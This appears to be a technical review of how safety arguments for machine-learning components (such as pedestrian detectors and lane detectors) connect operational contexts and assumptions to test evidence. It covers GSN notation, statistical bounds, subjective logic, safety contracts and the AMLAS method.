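# The gap between stated operational contexts and test evidence in machine-learning safety arguments

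## Safety arguments, operational contexts and the evidence they need

A safety argument is a structured chain of claims, reasoning and evidence intended to show that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Together, the argument and its evidence form a safety case, and in many industries writing, reviewing and accepting safety cases is central to safety work. Engineers now also write safety arguments for machine-learning (ML) components, which are parts of a larger system that get their behaviour from training data. Many published arguments describe the component's operating environment, or require the component to cope with changes in it, but include no test that shows how the component behaves in those conditions.

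One example is a pedestrian detector, a neural network that marks people in a car's camera images so that the car can brake for them. Its makers trained it on thousands of street scenes in which annotators had drawn a box around every person. They now want to claim that the detector is safe enough for driving in one city, by day and by night, in dry weather and in rain. To support this claim, they have to define those conditions and show how often the detector misses someone in them.

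### Goals, assumptions and evidence

Engineers commonly draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language that originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, reports that it is in common use for ML systems as well. One of the review's examples is SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case pairs a GSN argument with a monitor for unfamiliar inputs. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a community interest company in England, publishes the notation's rules, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) sets out its main elements:

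- A goal is a claim, such as "the detector misses an acceptably small share of pedestrians in the city".
- A strategy explains how a goal follows from the smaller goals beneath it, for instance by going through each kind of weather in turn.
- A solution is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context node defines or limits what a claim is about, for instance by pointing to the document that describes the city's roads.
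- An assumption is a statement that the author takes as true, such as "the camera lens is clean".

Two kinds of arrow connect these elements. A solid arrowhead means "supported by" and may run from a goal to other goals, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to goals. A hollow arrowhead means "in the context of" and runs from a goal or strategy to a context node or an assumption. The core notation has no way to attach supporting evidence to either a context node or an assumption. A goal must eventually lead to a solution, and an author can mark an unfinished goal with a hollow diamond. SCSC defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An assumption applies to the whole argument below the point where it is attached, so authors don't have to repeat it next to the test results that depend on it.

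An author can therefore remove the need to test a requirement by writing it as an assumption. If the makers of the pedestrian detector state "the detector finds pedestrians in rain" as a goal, they must support it with a test in rain. They can instead write "rain does not materially degrade the camera image" in an oval beside the top goal, and the diagram will look complete without further evidence. They may do this in good faith, because the camera's supplier may know how the lens behaves when wet and the assumption may record that somebody else is responsible for the question. But the diagram doesn't show whether anyone asked the supplier.

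SCSC's own guidance has an example of this kind. An author claims that a system fails less than once in a million years, and puts "System has no common mode failures" in a context node. (In a common-mode failure, a single cause disables several parts at once.) SCSC advises writing the statement as an assumption. That is the correct notation, and it shows that the failure-rate claim depends on the statement. But the statement is a substantive claim about the system, and the diagram gives no evidence for it.

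Review does not reliably catch the problem. In the staged review that SCSC recommends, an early step looks for claims with no argument or evidence beneath them, and software may be able to do part of that work. Assumptions pass this check by design. Reviewers consider whether an assumption is believable only later, when they criticise the substance of the argument, and they must know the field well enough to notice what is missing.

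In this notation, an author can place a small solid square, called an "assurance claim point", on a link or a reference to evidence and attach a separate argument for trusting that link or evidence. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) applies this idea, taken from 2011 work by Hawkins and colleagues, to ML components. It separates three things that an author asserts in a safety argument: that the description of the surroundings and the assumptions is valid (asserted context), that the test results are sound and bear on the claim (asserted evidence), and that the conclusion follows from the goals and evidence beneath it (asserted inference).

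For the pedestrian detector, the asserted context would be faulty if the description of the city left out its tunnels. The asserted evidence would be faulty if annotators had overlooked people half hidden behind parked cars, because the test would not count it as an error when the detector missed them too. A reviewer could accept both the city description and the test report and still object to the inference from "finds 99% of pedestrians in single images" to "the car brakes in time", because the missed 1% might all be the same child over two seconds of video.

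Burton and Herd apply this kind of analysis to their own example, a pedestrian recogniser. They observe that "pedestrian" can be defined only in words, so evidence that the input space is well defined stays qualitative, and important features of people or streets may be absent from it. One measure they suggest is to require the recogniser to find every obstacle, human or not, which removes the need to define a pedestrian. They also examine a common safeguard, a mechanism that flags images unlike those in the training data, and find it open to doubt on all three counts. "Unlike" is hard to define when the ordinary inputs are themselves poorly defined. Unfamiliar inputs are rare, so measurements of how well the safeguard works are weak. It may also be unclear how far such inputs cause the recogniser's errors. Burton and Herd tested no recogniser, so their table shows where an argument could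 be weak but not how weak any actual argument is.

Their model argument also shows that an author can require evidence for part of an assumption. The distribution and types of objects that the component will meet are an assumption at the top of the argument. Further down, separate goals require evidence that the input space is well defined and that the datasets represent it.

### Operational context, design domain and profile

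Much of the content of context nodes and assumptions describes where the component will work, and three terms for this are easily confused. The operational context is the real conditions in which the component will work, whether or not anyone has written them down. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written description of the conditions engineers designed the system for, such as road type, weather and time of day. The operational profile gives the probability of each condition occurring in use.

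Suppose the ODD for the pedestrian detector lists rain. This means the makers intend the car to drive in rain, but it doesn't specify how much rain there will be. If it rains 40% of the time in the city, that figure belongs to the operational profile. Now suppose that on a few winter mornings the city gets freezing drizzle, which leaves a thin, uneven film of ice on the glass in front of the camera. Nobody who wrote the ODD thought of freezing drizzle, but the car will encounter it and it is still part of the operational context. A reader cannot tell from the ODD whether "rain" was meant to cover it.

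The detector's overall miss rate depends on the profile as well as the ODD. In an invented example, the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 5% in rain. If a tenth of the pedestrians in the test set appear in rain, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. In the city, where it rains 40% of the time, the rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, assuming about as many people are on the streets in rain as in dry weather. The reported rate is therefore little more than half the real one, even though the ODD is the same and every test result is correct. Neither calculation includes freezing drizzle, because there is no frequency or miss rate for it.

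Burton and Herd give a general definition in which a component is acceptably safe if its output is likely enough to meet the safety requirements over the inputs that satisfy the assumptions. That probability depends on how likely each input is in the ODD. They write that nobody can characterise this distribution perfectly for something as complicated as driving. When engineers estimate the probability by simply counting failures in a test set, they treat all inputs as equally likely, without having chosen that profile. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of safety-relevant ML components, makes the weighting explicit. It divides the ODD into situations by weather, lighting and similar dimensions, estimates how the component fails in each, and then combines the results according to context. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which proposes a framework for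 robots and similar systems, likewise says that the top claim of an assurance case should specify the distribution of tasks as well as the operating domain.

All this matters more because passing a test is weak evidence that a learned component will behave safely in similar conditions. In conventional software, a programmer works from a written requirement, reviewers can trace the requirement to the code, and a test of one value is usually good evidence for other values that take the same path through the program. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) points out that for a learned component, the data encode the requirements. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) concludes that the specification is therefore always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on the component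 giving an input between two training examples a response between theirs, which some ML algorithms do not readily do. Training also favours common cases over rare ones and can produce a component that relies on accidental cues, as when a system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector could similarly come to depend on pavements and would still pass every test in which people stand on them. Existing methods of formal proof cover narrow properties and do not scale to large networks, so verification has to rely on tests despite their limits.

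### Four forms of the evidence gap

An evidence gap is a context, assumption or requirement stated in a safety argument that no test result adequately supports. How a gap arises matters because different kinds of gaps need very different repairs.

Sometimes nobody has specified a test. The argument for the pedestrian detector might require it to be "robust to changes in the weather" without stating which changes, how large, or what miss rate would count as failure. Someone has to make those decisions before anyone can collect data.

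In other cases a proper test plan exists but nobody carried it out. The makers planned two hundred night runs past a dummy in heavy rain, but the season stayed dry. They still need time and money to run the tests. The gap can be hard to spot on a diagram because a GSN solution is only a reference. A circle labelled "night rain test report" looks the same before the report exists as after. SCSC tells reviewers to check that the cited items exist and that they support the claims made for them.

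A different failure occurs when engineers run a test well but on data that do not represent the operational context. The images may come from a drier city, a simulator, or the previous version of the camera. Burton and Herd note that synthetic images reduce labelling errors but raise the risk that the images, or the proportions of different kinds of image, do not match the place of use. Someone reading a diagram of the safety argument would barely notice this gap, because the goal is linked to genuine evidence.

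*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) notes that GSN and similar notations leave the scope of evidence to the analyst. The notation therefore also doesn't show when test conditions differ from those in the safety claim. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that future frameworks connect each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions under which that evidence stays valid. A test report would then include the test conditions, making a mismatch with the claim easier to see.

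The context can also be too vague to test. If it is given as "normal urban conditions", no result could count against the safety argument, because any bad result might come from conditions that were not normal. More testing is useless until someone rewrites the context. A context can also be too precise. SCSC gives the example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays, which is easy to test but of little use to anyone who wants to operate the system.

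Not every assumption in a safety argument needs a test. According to *CUBICS*, complete statistical evidence for a whole system is typically neither available nor required in current industrial practice, and safety cases combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest. An assumption that the camera is bolted on straight may need only an inspection record, but an assumption about how a neural network responds to rain needs testing, because reasoning alone is a poor guide to what the network has learned.

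### Three ways of bounding behaviour

The way the author limits what the component may do partly determines where an evidence gap is likely to appear. In an argument from measured performance, the author reports how often the component fails on test data and claims that the failure rate in use will be acceptable. In an argument from specified function, the author states what the component must do whenever certain assumptions hold, often in a safety contract, and claims that it does so. In an argument from known insufficiencies, the author follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 by listing the component's weaknesses and the conditions that expose them, and claims that designers have removed or contained each weakness.

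The division is a convenient way to sort published arguments, but most of them mix the three. The top claim of Burton and Herd's model argument is a contract that includes an acceptable failure rate, and its strategy works through insufficiencies and their causes. Freezing drizzle would cause trouble in every part of this argument, because the failure rate would not account for it, the contract's assumptions might not cover it, and the list of insufficiencies would have no entry for ice on the glass.

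## Arguments from measured performance

An argument from measured performance centres on a numerical target. For example, the makers of the pedestrian detector might claim that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in a thousand on the city's streets.

Someone must first choose a target for the whole vehicle. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) name two principles that can be used to set it in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Under minimum endogenous mortality, a new system must not add significantly to the risk of death for the people who are least likely to die of natural causes. Under a positive risk balance, it must do less harm than whatever it replaces, which for a car means human drivers. Engineers then divide the target among the components, often with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into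 an accident. A detector that shares its task with a radar can have a looser target than one that works alone, as long as the two rarely fail together.

### The zero-failure bound

The easiest result to interpret is a long test without a failure. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p and its makers test it on n pedestrians, each an independent trial. The probability that it finds all of them is (1 − p)^n. A clean run would be unlikely if p were large, so a clean run is evidence that p is small. To see how small, one looks for the miss rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

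(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

A test in which a detector misses none of 3,000 pedestrians supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its miss rate is below one in a thousand. The 95% describes the method, not this particular detector. If the true miss rate were one in a thousand or higher, a test of that length would produce no misses at most 5% of the time.

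For driving, distance takes the place of trials. If collisions happen on average once every D kilometres, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−d/D), which falls to 5% when d is about three times D. For an illustrative target of 3.85 million km between collisions, showing with 95% confidence that a car does at least that well would require about 11.6 million km without a collision. At an average of 50 km/h, this would take one car about 26 years of uninterrupted driving, or a fleet of a hundred about three months. A single collision would raise the required distance to about 18.3 million km, even if the car meets the target.

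The bound depends on four premises, and a test run with no misses does not establish any of them. One is that the trials are independent. A camera that takes 25 images a second records 3,000 in two minutes. If they all show the same man walking beside a fence, the detector has passed closer to one trial than 3,000. Suppose 40,000 test images come from 400 video clips, and the detector either succeeds or fails on a whole clip. Then n is 400, and the bound on the miss rate is 0.75% instead of 0.0075%.

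The trials must also come from a fixed operational profile. If the city gets wetter or opens a street to cyclists, the old result applies to a mix of conditions that no longer exists. Retraining the detector causes a similar problem, because the earlier test kilometres were driven with a different component. The labels must be correct, and the test data must match the profile in both the conditions it includes and how often each occurs.

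Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, write the general problem as an approximate equality:

share of test samples that pass ≈ probability, weighted by the operational profile, that the component meets its safety guarantees

The two sides differ both in their data and in what they describe. The left side is something engineers can measure, such as recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. The right side contains guarantees about things like avoiding hazardous actions, which nobody can observe directly in the model's outputs during development. An author who reports only a test score assumes that the difference between the two sides is small enough to ignore.

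### From a test score to a performance claim

Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (2019), treat this assumption as a claim that needs a separate argument. They start from the ideal that the model's output matches the specification for every possible input. Nobody can write that specification for pedestrians, so they require only that the model meet a safety contract, whose guarantees apply when its assumptions hold. Because a learned component will sometimes break a guarantee, they relax this further and require only that the probability of meeting the guarantee exceeds a threshold, which they call the contract performance.

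Engineers cannot observe that probability. They can take a sample of inputs, compute some measure from it, such as the share of tests passed, and compare the measure with a target. The safety argument then depends on one step:

measure on the sample > measurement target ⇒ probability of keeping the guarantees > contract performance

Testing can establish the left side of the implication, but Burton and colleagues only postulate that the right side follows. They list what an author would have to show to justify the implication. An assurance claim point attached to the test data covers the sample, which must be able to expose the faults that would violate the requirements and must represent the input domain. A second claim point, attached to the test results, covers the measure, which must correlate with contract performance and extrapolate to the whole input domain, even when some causes of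 failure are unknown. If an author combines several kinds of evidence, the component must meet a separate target for each.

Burton and colleagues' case study is a pedestrian recogniser. Its requirements use letters as placeholders for the figures an actual safety case would give: the recogniser must miss less than FN% of pedestrians per frame, and must find people of whom C% is hidden. The researchers concentrated on partly hidden pedestrians and wanted to know whether counting how many the network found in a test set would reveal the relevant faults. They trained a small image network, SqueezeNet, on CityPersons, a collection of street scenes, and looked for feature maps (internal outputs that respond to a particular visual pattern) that reacted to the lower half of the body. Then they masked the lower half of every detected pedestrian in 383 images from Munich and compared the reactions.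 Ten such maps responded to the lower body in 80% to 85% of cases before masking and in 5% to 25% afterwards.

The experiment found feature maps that respond to legs and, as expected, become less active when the legs are no longer visible. This matters because a detector that relies on legs could score well on a test set in which parked cars seldom hide people's legs. Counting the pedestrians it missed would not show why it missed them. However, the experiment measured activations, not missed pedestrians, so it points to a possible weakness without showing how often the recogniser would fail because of it.

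The case study contains no operational profile, so it doesn't establish how often street furniture or prams hide pedestrians where the car will drive, or whether the Munich images reflect that frequency. The paper treats representativeness as a claim that still needs support. It acknowledges that a test set probably shares the training set's biases, and that even a set with the right distribution of features may lack rare, critical cases. It leaves the validity of the assumptions about the ODD to the system-level argument. The design therefore gives authors a precise list of the missing evidence, which they have to find elsewhere.

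### A failure rate summed over small cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, put the operational profile into the calculation itself. Their quantity of interest is the probability that a classifier gets the next random input wrong, where "random" means drawn from the operational profile. Computing it directly would require the profile and the correct answer for every possible input. They divide the input space into small cells instead and write

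λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier gets an input from that cell wrong. It is the calculation for rain and dry weather again, with cells in place of weather. (CUBICS works with larger units, named situations that a person can recognise.)

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a set of points in a square, a challenge that Siemens Mobility had posed. The classifier has to assign each point to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The cells must be small enough that all inputs in a cell have the same correct label. They therefore measure the smallest distance between points with different labels, which is 0.004013, and choose cells with sides of 0.004, giving 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.

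They obtain the operational profile by kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hump on every data point and adds the humps together. They estimate Opᵢ by multiplying the height of the resulting surface at the centre of a cell by the cell's area. To estimate λᵢ, they draw random points inside the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. This measures both accuracy and robustness to small changes in the input, because a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell scores badly.

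To count errors, however, Dong and colleagues need to know the correct label. If a cell contains data points, they take the label from those points, but if the points disagree, they assume the worst and set λᵢ to 1. For a cell with no data, they use a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions. They accept that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label those regions if they can be found.

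The classifier got 1.8% of its test points wrong. The cell method gives an expected error probability of 0.49%, and its upper bound at 97.5% confidence rounds to the same figure. Dong and colleagues define this bound as the estimate plus 1.96 standard deviations. They print a variance of 0.000004, which implies a standard deviation of 0.002 and a bound near 0.9%. Adding 1.96 times the variance, instead of the standard deviation, gives their printed bound. Either the column labelled "variance" contains standard deviations, or the bound is too low by almost half.

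If the test points came from the operational profile, the test error would estimate the same probability, and the two figures, 0.49% and 1.8%, should differ only by chance. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of the classifier. The rule for empty cells may also contribute. The classifier's own votes decide the label of an empty cell, so if it is consistently wrong throughout the cell, the cell counts as free of errors. The method is therefore most lenient where there are no data, which is a small example of the evidence gap.

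Images need a further approximation because a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and no dataset could fill the cells of such a space. Dong and colleagues use a neural network to compress each image to a handful of numbers, estimate the profile in the compressed space, and test small neighbourhoods around randomly selected images. They then average the error rates, weighted by the estimated profile. Here they treat the choice of neighbourhoods as the only important source of uncertainty, so the confidence bound leaves out uncertainty about the profile. The weighting may also count common kinds of image twice. It does so if the images already occur in proportion to the profile, as the method assumes, and each is equally likely to be selected.

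Dong and colleagues tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and similar equipment. Its detector had to recognise six objects, including an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed images, reduced the estimated error probability. But on a physical ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, the same kind of training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that an argument reporting only robustness would omit. Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

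In both cases, the operational profile came from the collected images. The method assumes that the dataset "statistically represents" operation, but Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in practice, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model performs well on every class. They did not compare the profile with records of real missions. In a simulated tank, how often the camera sees an oil barrel depends on where the experimenters put it. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, or re-estimating the profile during operation, which is practical because it needs no labels. The target has a similar weakness, because they propose the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark for the underwater vehicle but note that statistics on it may be lacking.

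### Terms for scope and label errors

Kläs and colleagues keep the plain test count and add a term for each source of error they can quantify. Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when the component overlooks a sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. They require 99.99% confidence that the probability of such a failure is below 0.002.

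The initial calculation assumes that the car never leaves its intended scope and that the test data are perfect. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the target failure rate of 0.002 corresponds to 200 misses. To be 99.99% confident that the true rate is below the target, the car's makers must observe fewer than 149 misses.

Now suppose the car sometimes operates outside the scope, because it has crossed into France or because Germany has redesigned its signs. Nobody can draw a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If f is the upper bound on the failure rate from testing and q is the probability of use outside the scope, then

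probability of a dangerous failure ≤ f × (1 − q) + q

In this example, q is 0.0005, so out-of-scope use takes up a quarter of the target and f must now be no more than about 0.0015. A real project would estimate q from fleet data on where vehicles have driven, recorded images, the rate at which signs change, and expert judgement, which should be pessimistic. The estimate would also grow with time since the analysis.

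Mechanisms that work during operation can win some of this back. If c is the share of dangerous failures that such a mechanism catches, and g is the share of out-of-scope use that it detects, the formula becomes

probability of a dangerous failure ≤ f × (1 − q − c) + q × (1 − g)

In the example, the mechanism detects 85 of about 200 failures in testing, which supports a value of only 0.30 for c at the required confidence. For g, Kläs and colleagues use a satellite-position check. They assume that half of all out-of-scope use happens outside Germany and that the check detects 99% of it, so g is 0.495. They give no figure for more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because there is no representative set of out-of-scope inputs to test them on.

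Label errors enter last. In the worst case, every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, so the rate of label errors has to be added to the measured failure rate. Kläs and colleagues assume one wrong label in a thousand, and the effect on the permitted failure rate is considerable:

| What the argument includes | Permitted failure rate in testing, perfect labels | Permitted rate, 0.1% of labels wrong |
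|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also detection of failures during operation | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also the position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

These rates are upper bounds at 99.99% confidence, so the permitted counts are lower than the rates suggest. The limit is 149 misses in 100,000 images when only test results count. Allowing for label errors reduces it to 64, and also allowing for out-of-scope use reduces it to about 25. If label errors rose to 0.15%, they and the out-of-scope term would together use up the whole target of 0.002. Then, without the detection mechanisms, even a perfect test result could not support the claim. More test images would not help unless the labels also improved.

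All of the figures are invented, and Kläs and colleagues had not yet applied the argument to a real component. The argument also treats the operational profile unevenly. It includes a term for how often the component is used outside its scope, and there is a plausible way to estimate that frequency. Inside the scope, it requires only that the distribution of test inputs match the distribution in use. Kläs and colleagues say that this condition needs evidence, but they leave quantifying it for later work. A safety argument could therefore include a careful estimate of how often the car leaves Germany but no estimate of how often branches or snow cover a German stop sign.

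### Subjective opinions

Subjective logic offers a way to put numbers on doubts of this kind. It represents a judgement about a statement as a subjective opinion, which consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1, together with a prior probability. The prior is the probability one would give the statement without any evidence. In test results, r successes and s failures produce the following opinion:

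belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated success rate is the belief plus the product of the prior and the uncertainty. With a prior of 0.5 and no tests, the uncertainty is 1 and the estimate is 0.5. Nine successes in ten tests give a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17. Nine hundred successes in a thousand tests give a belief of about 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.002, so the two results have different opinions even though both are 90% success rates. Each opinion also corresponds to a probability distribution over possible success rates, which can be used to calculate a confidence interval.

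Trust discounting accounts for doubt about the evidence. It uses a separate opinion about whether the evidence is trustworthy, and multiplies both belief and disbelief in the test result by the belief that the evidence is trustworthy. The amount removed from belief and disbelief is added to uncertainty. If there are several doubts, the multiplication is repeated for each one.

Herd and Burton assess a network that recognises German traffic signs. The network found 470 of 480 images of construction-site signs, a recall of 98%, but with so few images the 95% interval extends down to 95.6%. They reduce this lower bound to 94% to account for imperfect calibration, because the network's stated confidence doesn't quite match how often it is right. They recommend using at most 94% in a safety assessment.

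In their last step, they consider the operational context by asking what share of the combinations of ODD conditions, such as wet road, evening and fog, the dataset covers. They try assumed values instead of measuring the sign dataset's coverage, although coverage influences the result more than any other quantity. If coverage were 99%, the lower end of the interval would be 91%, and at 90% coverage it would be about 70%.

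A much larger test does not remove the problem. In an invented example, a component passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%, against a target of 98%. The author puts the belief in the labels at 0.995 and the belief in representativeness at 0.99. Discounting for these doubts lowers the estimate to 98.76%, which is still above the target. But the lower end of the 95% interval falls to about 96%, so the test no longer supports a claim of 98% recall at that confidence.

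The product of the two beliefs is about 0.985, which leaves an uncertainty of 0.015. Forty thousand more tests of the same kind would barely reduce this uncertainty, because it comes almost entirely from doubts about the data. If the data were not in doubt, about 130 tests would leave the same uncertainty. Developers could strengthen the claim more by having a sample of the labels checked, or by finding out how the test conditions compare with those in use.

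The weak point is the source of the beliefs. An audit can support a figure for label quality, but a belief of 0.99 in representativeness may be only someone's judgement. Herd and Burton acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how well the resulting distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. Trust discounting also ignores the direction of an error. When the pedestrian detector's test set contained too little rain, the right response was to use the city's rainfall to correct the miss rate from 1.4% to 2.6%. Discounting would have widened the interval and pulled the estimate towards 50%, whether the test set had too little rain or too much.

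The calculation also covers only the doubts that an author enters. In the example with 40,000 tests, robustness to small perturbations, absence of bias and good calibration are assumptions, so doubts about them do not affect the 98.76%. An author could add each of them to the chain as a further opinion. Herd and Burton did this for calibration, using measured data. Sampling within cells, as Dong and colleagues do, would provide a figure for robustness to small perturbations. Absence of bias is harder to add, because the author would have to specify which groups or conditions the component must treat alike and would need enough test data from each.

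## Arguments from specified function

An argument from specified function begins with decisions about the specification, such as which people the detector has to treat alike.

### Safety contracts

A safety contract has two parts: assumptions, A, about the component's inputs and surroundings, and guarantees, G, about its output. A component f keeps the contract if

for every input x: A(x) ⇒ G(x, f(x))

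Here f(x) is the component's output for the input x. The contract puts no limit on the output when an assumption fails. If the contract for the pedestrian detector assumes clean glass in front of the camera, the detector can miss every pedestrian when freezing drizzle coats the glass and still satisfy the contract. Each extra assumption makes the contract easier to satisfy but less useful, because another part of the car, or its operator, must ensure that the assumption holds.

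*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017), an early paper in this line of work, used an assurance case structure to examine learned driving functions, particularly weaknesses in convolutional neural networks, which are commonly used for images. Two of its three authors were also on the team (Burton and colleagues, 2019) that built a safety argument around a contract and replaced "for every input" with a required probability.

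The table below shows a possible contract for the pedestrian detector. The limits of 50 m, one missed frame in five and 50 cm come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). The limit on occlusion is invented.

| Clause | Content | Tested or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: conditions | The car is in the city, by day or night, in dry weather or rain | Testers can choose matching images, but only the vehicle can make sure it stays in these conditions |
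| Assumption: range | The person is upright and at most 50 m away | Testers can select for this if they know the distances |
| Assumption: occlusion | At most half of the person is hidden | Testers can select for this if the labels record it |
| Assumption: camera | The glass is clean and the camera works as it did in the tests | Assumed; a test of the detector cannot establish it |
| Assumption: tracking | The next component tolerates one missed frame in five | Assumed here; a test of that component could support it |
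| Guarantee: sequence | The detector marks the person in at least four of any five consecutive frames | Testable on labelled video |
| Guarantee: position | The marked position is within 50 cm of the real one | Testable if someone has measured the real position |

Only the two guarantees are claims about the detector, and testers can check both on a sample of inputs. Because the limit on occlusion is an assumption rather than a guarantee, a child who is 60% hidden by a parked car falls outside the contract, and missing that child does not count as a failure of the detector. The vehicle's designers then have to account for the child in some other way, for instance by making the vehicle slow down beside parked cars.

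The limit of 50 m comes from a braking calculation. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that a car travelling at 60 km/h loses about 20 km/h per second on a damp road, and conclude that it needs around 50 m to stop. At that rate it would stop in three seconds and 25 m; 50 m is the distance it would cover in three seconds without slowing down. The error is on the safe side, because the extra 25 m leaves about a second and a half to detect the person and start braking.

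### From system requirements to evidence in AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a procedure for choosing a contract's clauses, which the definition of a contract does not. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, which developers repeat as results come in.

The input is a set of system safety requirements from an ordinary hazard analysis, such as "the car shall stop if a pedestrian is crossing". In the first stage, engineers define the ML component's part in meeting these requirements, without yet mentioning machine learning. For example, when the car is 50 m from a crossing, the component must identify the people on or near the crossing and their correct positions.

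In the second stage, the allocated requirement is translated into terms that an ML developer can use. The resulting requirements must always cover performance, with measurable targets, and robustness, meaning that the model copes with inputs similar but not identical to the training data. In examples from Hawkins and colleagues, the performance requirements are to locate a feature within 5 pixels and to recognise the presence of a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The robustness requirements are to do so in a defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.

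This translation depends on details of the system. If a camera image is 752 pixels wide and covers an angle of 45 degrees, 5 pixels correspond to a sideways error of about 28 cm at 50 m and about 55 cm at 100 m. A 5-pixel limit would therefore meet a 50 cm requirement at 50 m but not at 100 m.

The third stage turns the ML requirements into requirements on data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Developers then produce separate datasets for training, their own tests, and verification. The remaining stages cover training, verification on inputs not used in training, and tests of the component inside the whole system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports uses of the method in healthcare, cars and aerospace. The method mainly concerns models trained in advance on labelled examples, not generative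 models.

Each stage ends with an argument pattern, a GSN template with blanks for the developer to fill in. In the pattern for requirements, the claim that the ML requirements are a valid translation of the allocated ones needs evidence from expert review or simulation. The claim that the model satisfies the ML requirements branches into performance and robustness, then into a separate claim for every requirement, each of which needs a verification result. Assurance claim points require further arguments about the data and the training process.

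An author who follows the pattern has to provide a place for evidence under each ML requirement, so a requirement that only demanded robustness would be visibly incomplete. But the developer still chooses the target, the range of conditions and the size of the test, and must justify those choices. The acceptable level of risk comes from regulators, domain experts or the performance of existing systems. The pattern also contains an explicit assumption that the engineers defined the allocated requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues direct authors to support this assumption in the safety case for the whole system, so the component's argument alone would contain no evidence for it.

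Evidence about data can also look like evidence about behaviour. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, gives the example of a system that had failed to cope with people pushing bicycles. The data requirement is that the training set include enough of these people, and the evidence is an analysis showing that they are not under-represented. This supports the claim that the data is balanced, but the original requirement was that the system identify these people. To show that it does, the developers need a separate test that includes people pushing bicycles.

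### A chain of requirements for lane detection

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (ISSRE 2025), Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues tried to work out in detail how to get from a hazard to a numerical requirement that a developer can test, which AMLAS describes only in general terms. Their example is a car that keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s, using a neural network to find the lane markings in camera images.

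They write requirements on the ML component in a fixed form. Each names the context, any condition, a metric, a limit, the number of inputs over which the limit applies, a permitted probability of failure and a level of confidence. They leave the confidence for later work. The chain runs through four levels:

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
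| Perception | Do not misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 frames in a row; do not extrapolate from old markings for more than 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Limit position errors, false markings, missed markings and long runs of frames without a detection |
| ML model | Accuracy at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; average squared position error below 0.66 m |

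Precision is the share of reported markings that are real. Shahbeigi and colleagues report no test results for any requirement at any level. They mention offline validation as one reason for their accuracy threshold but do not report the results.

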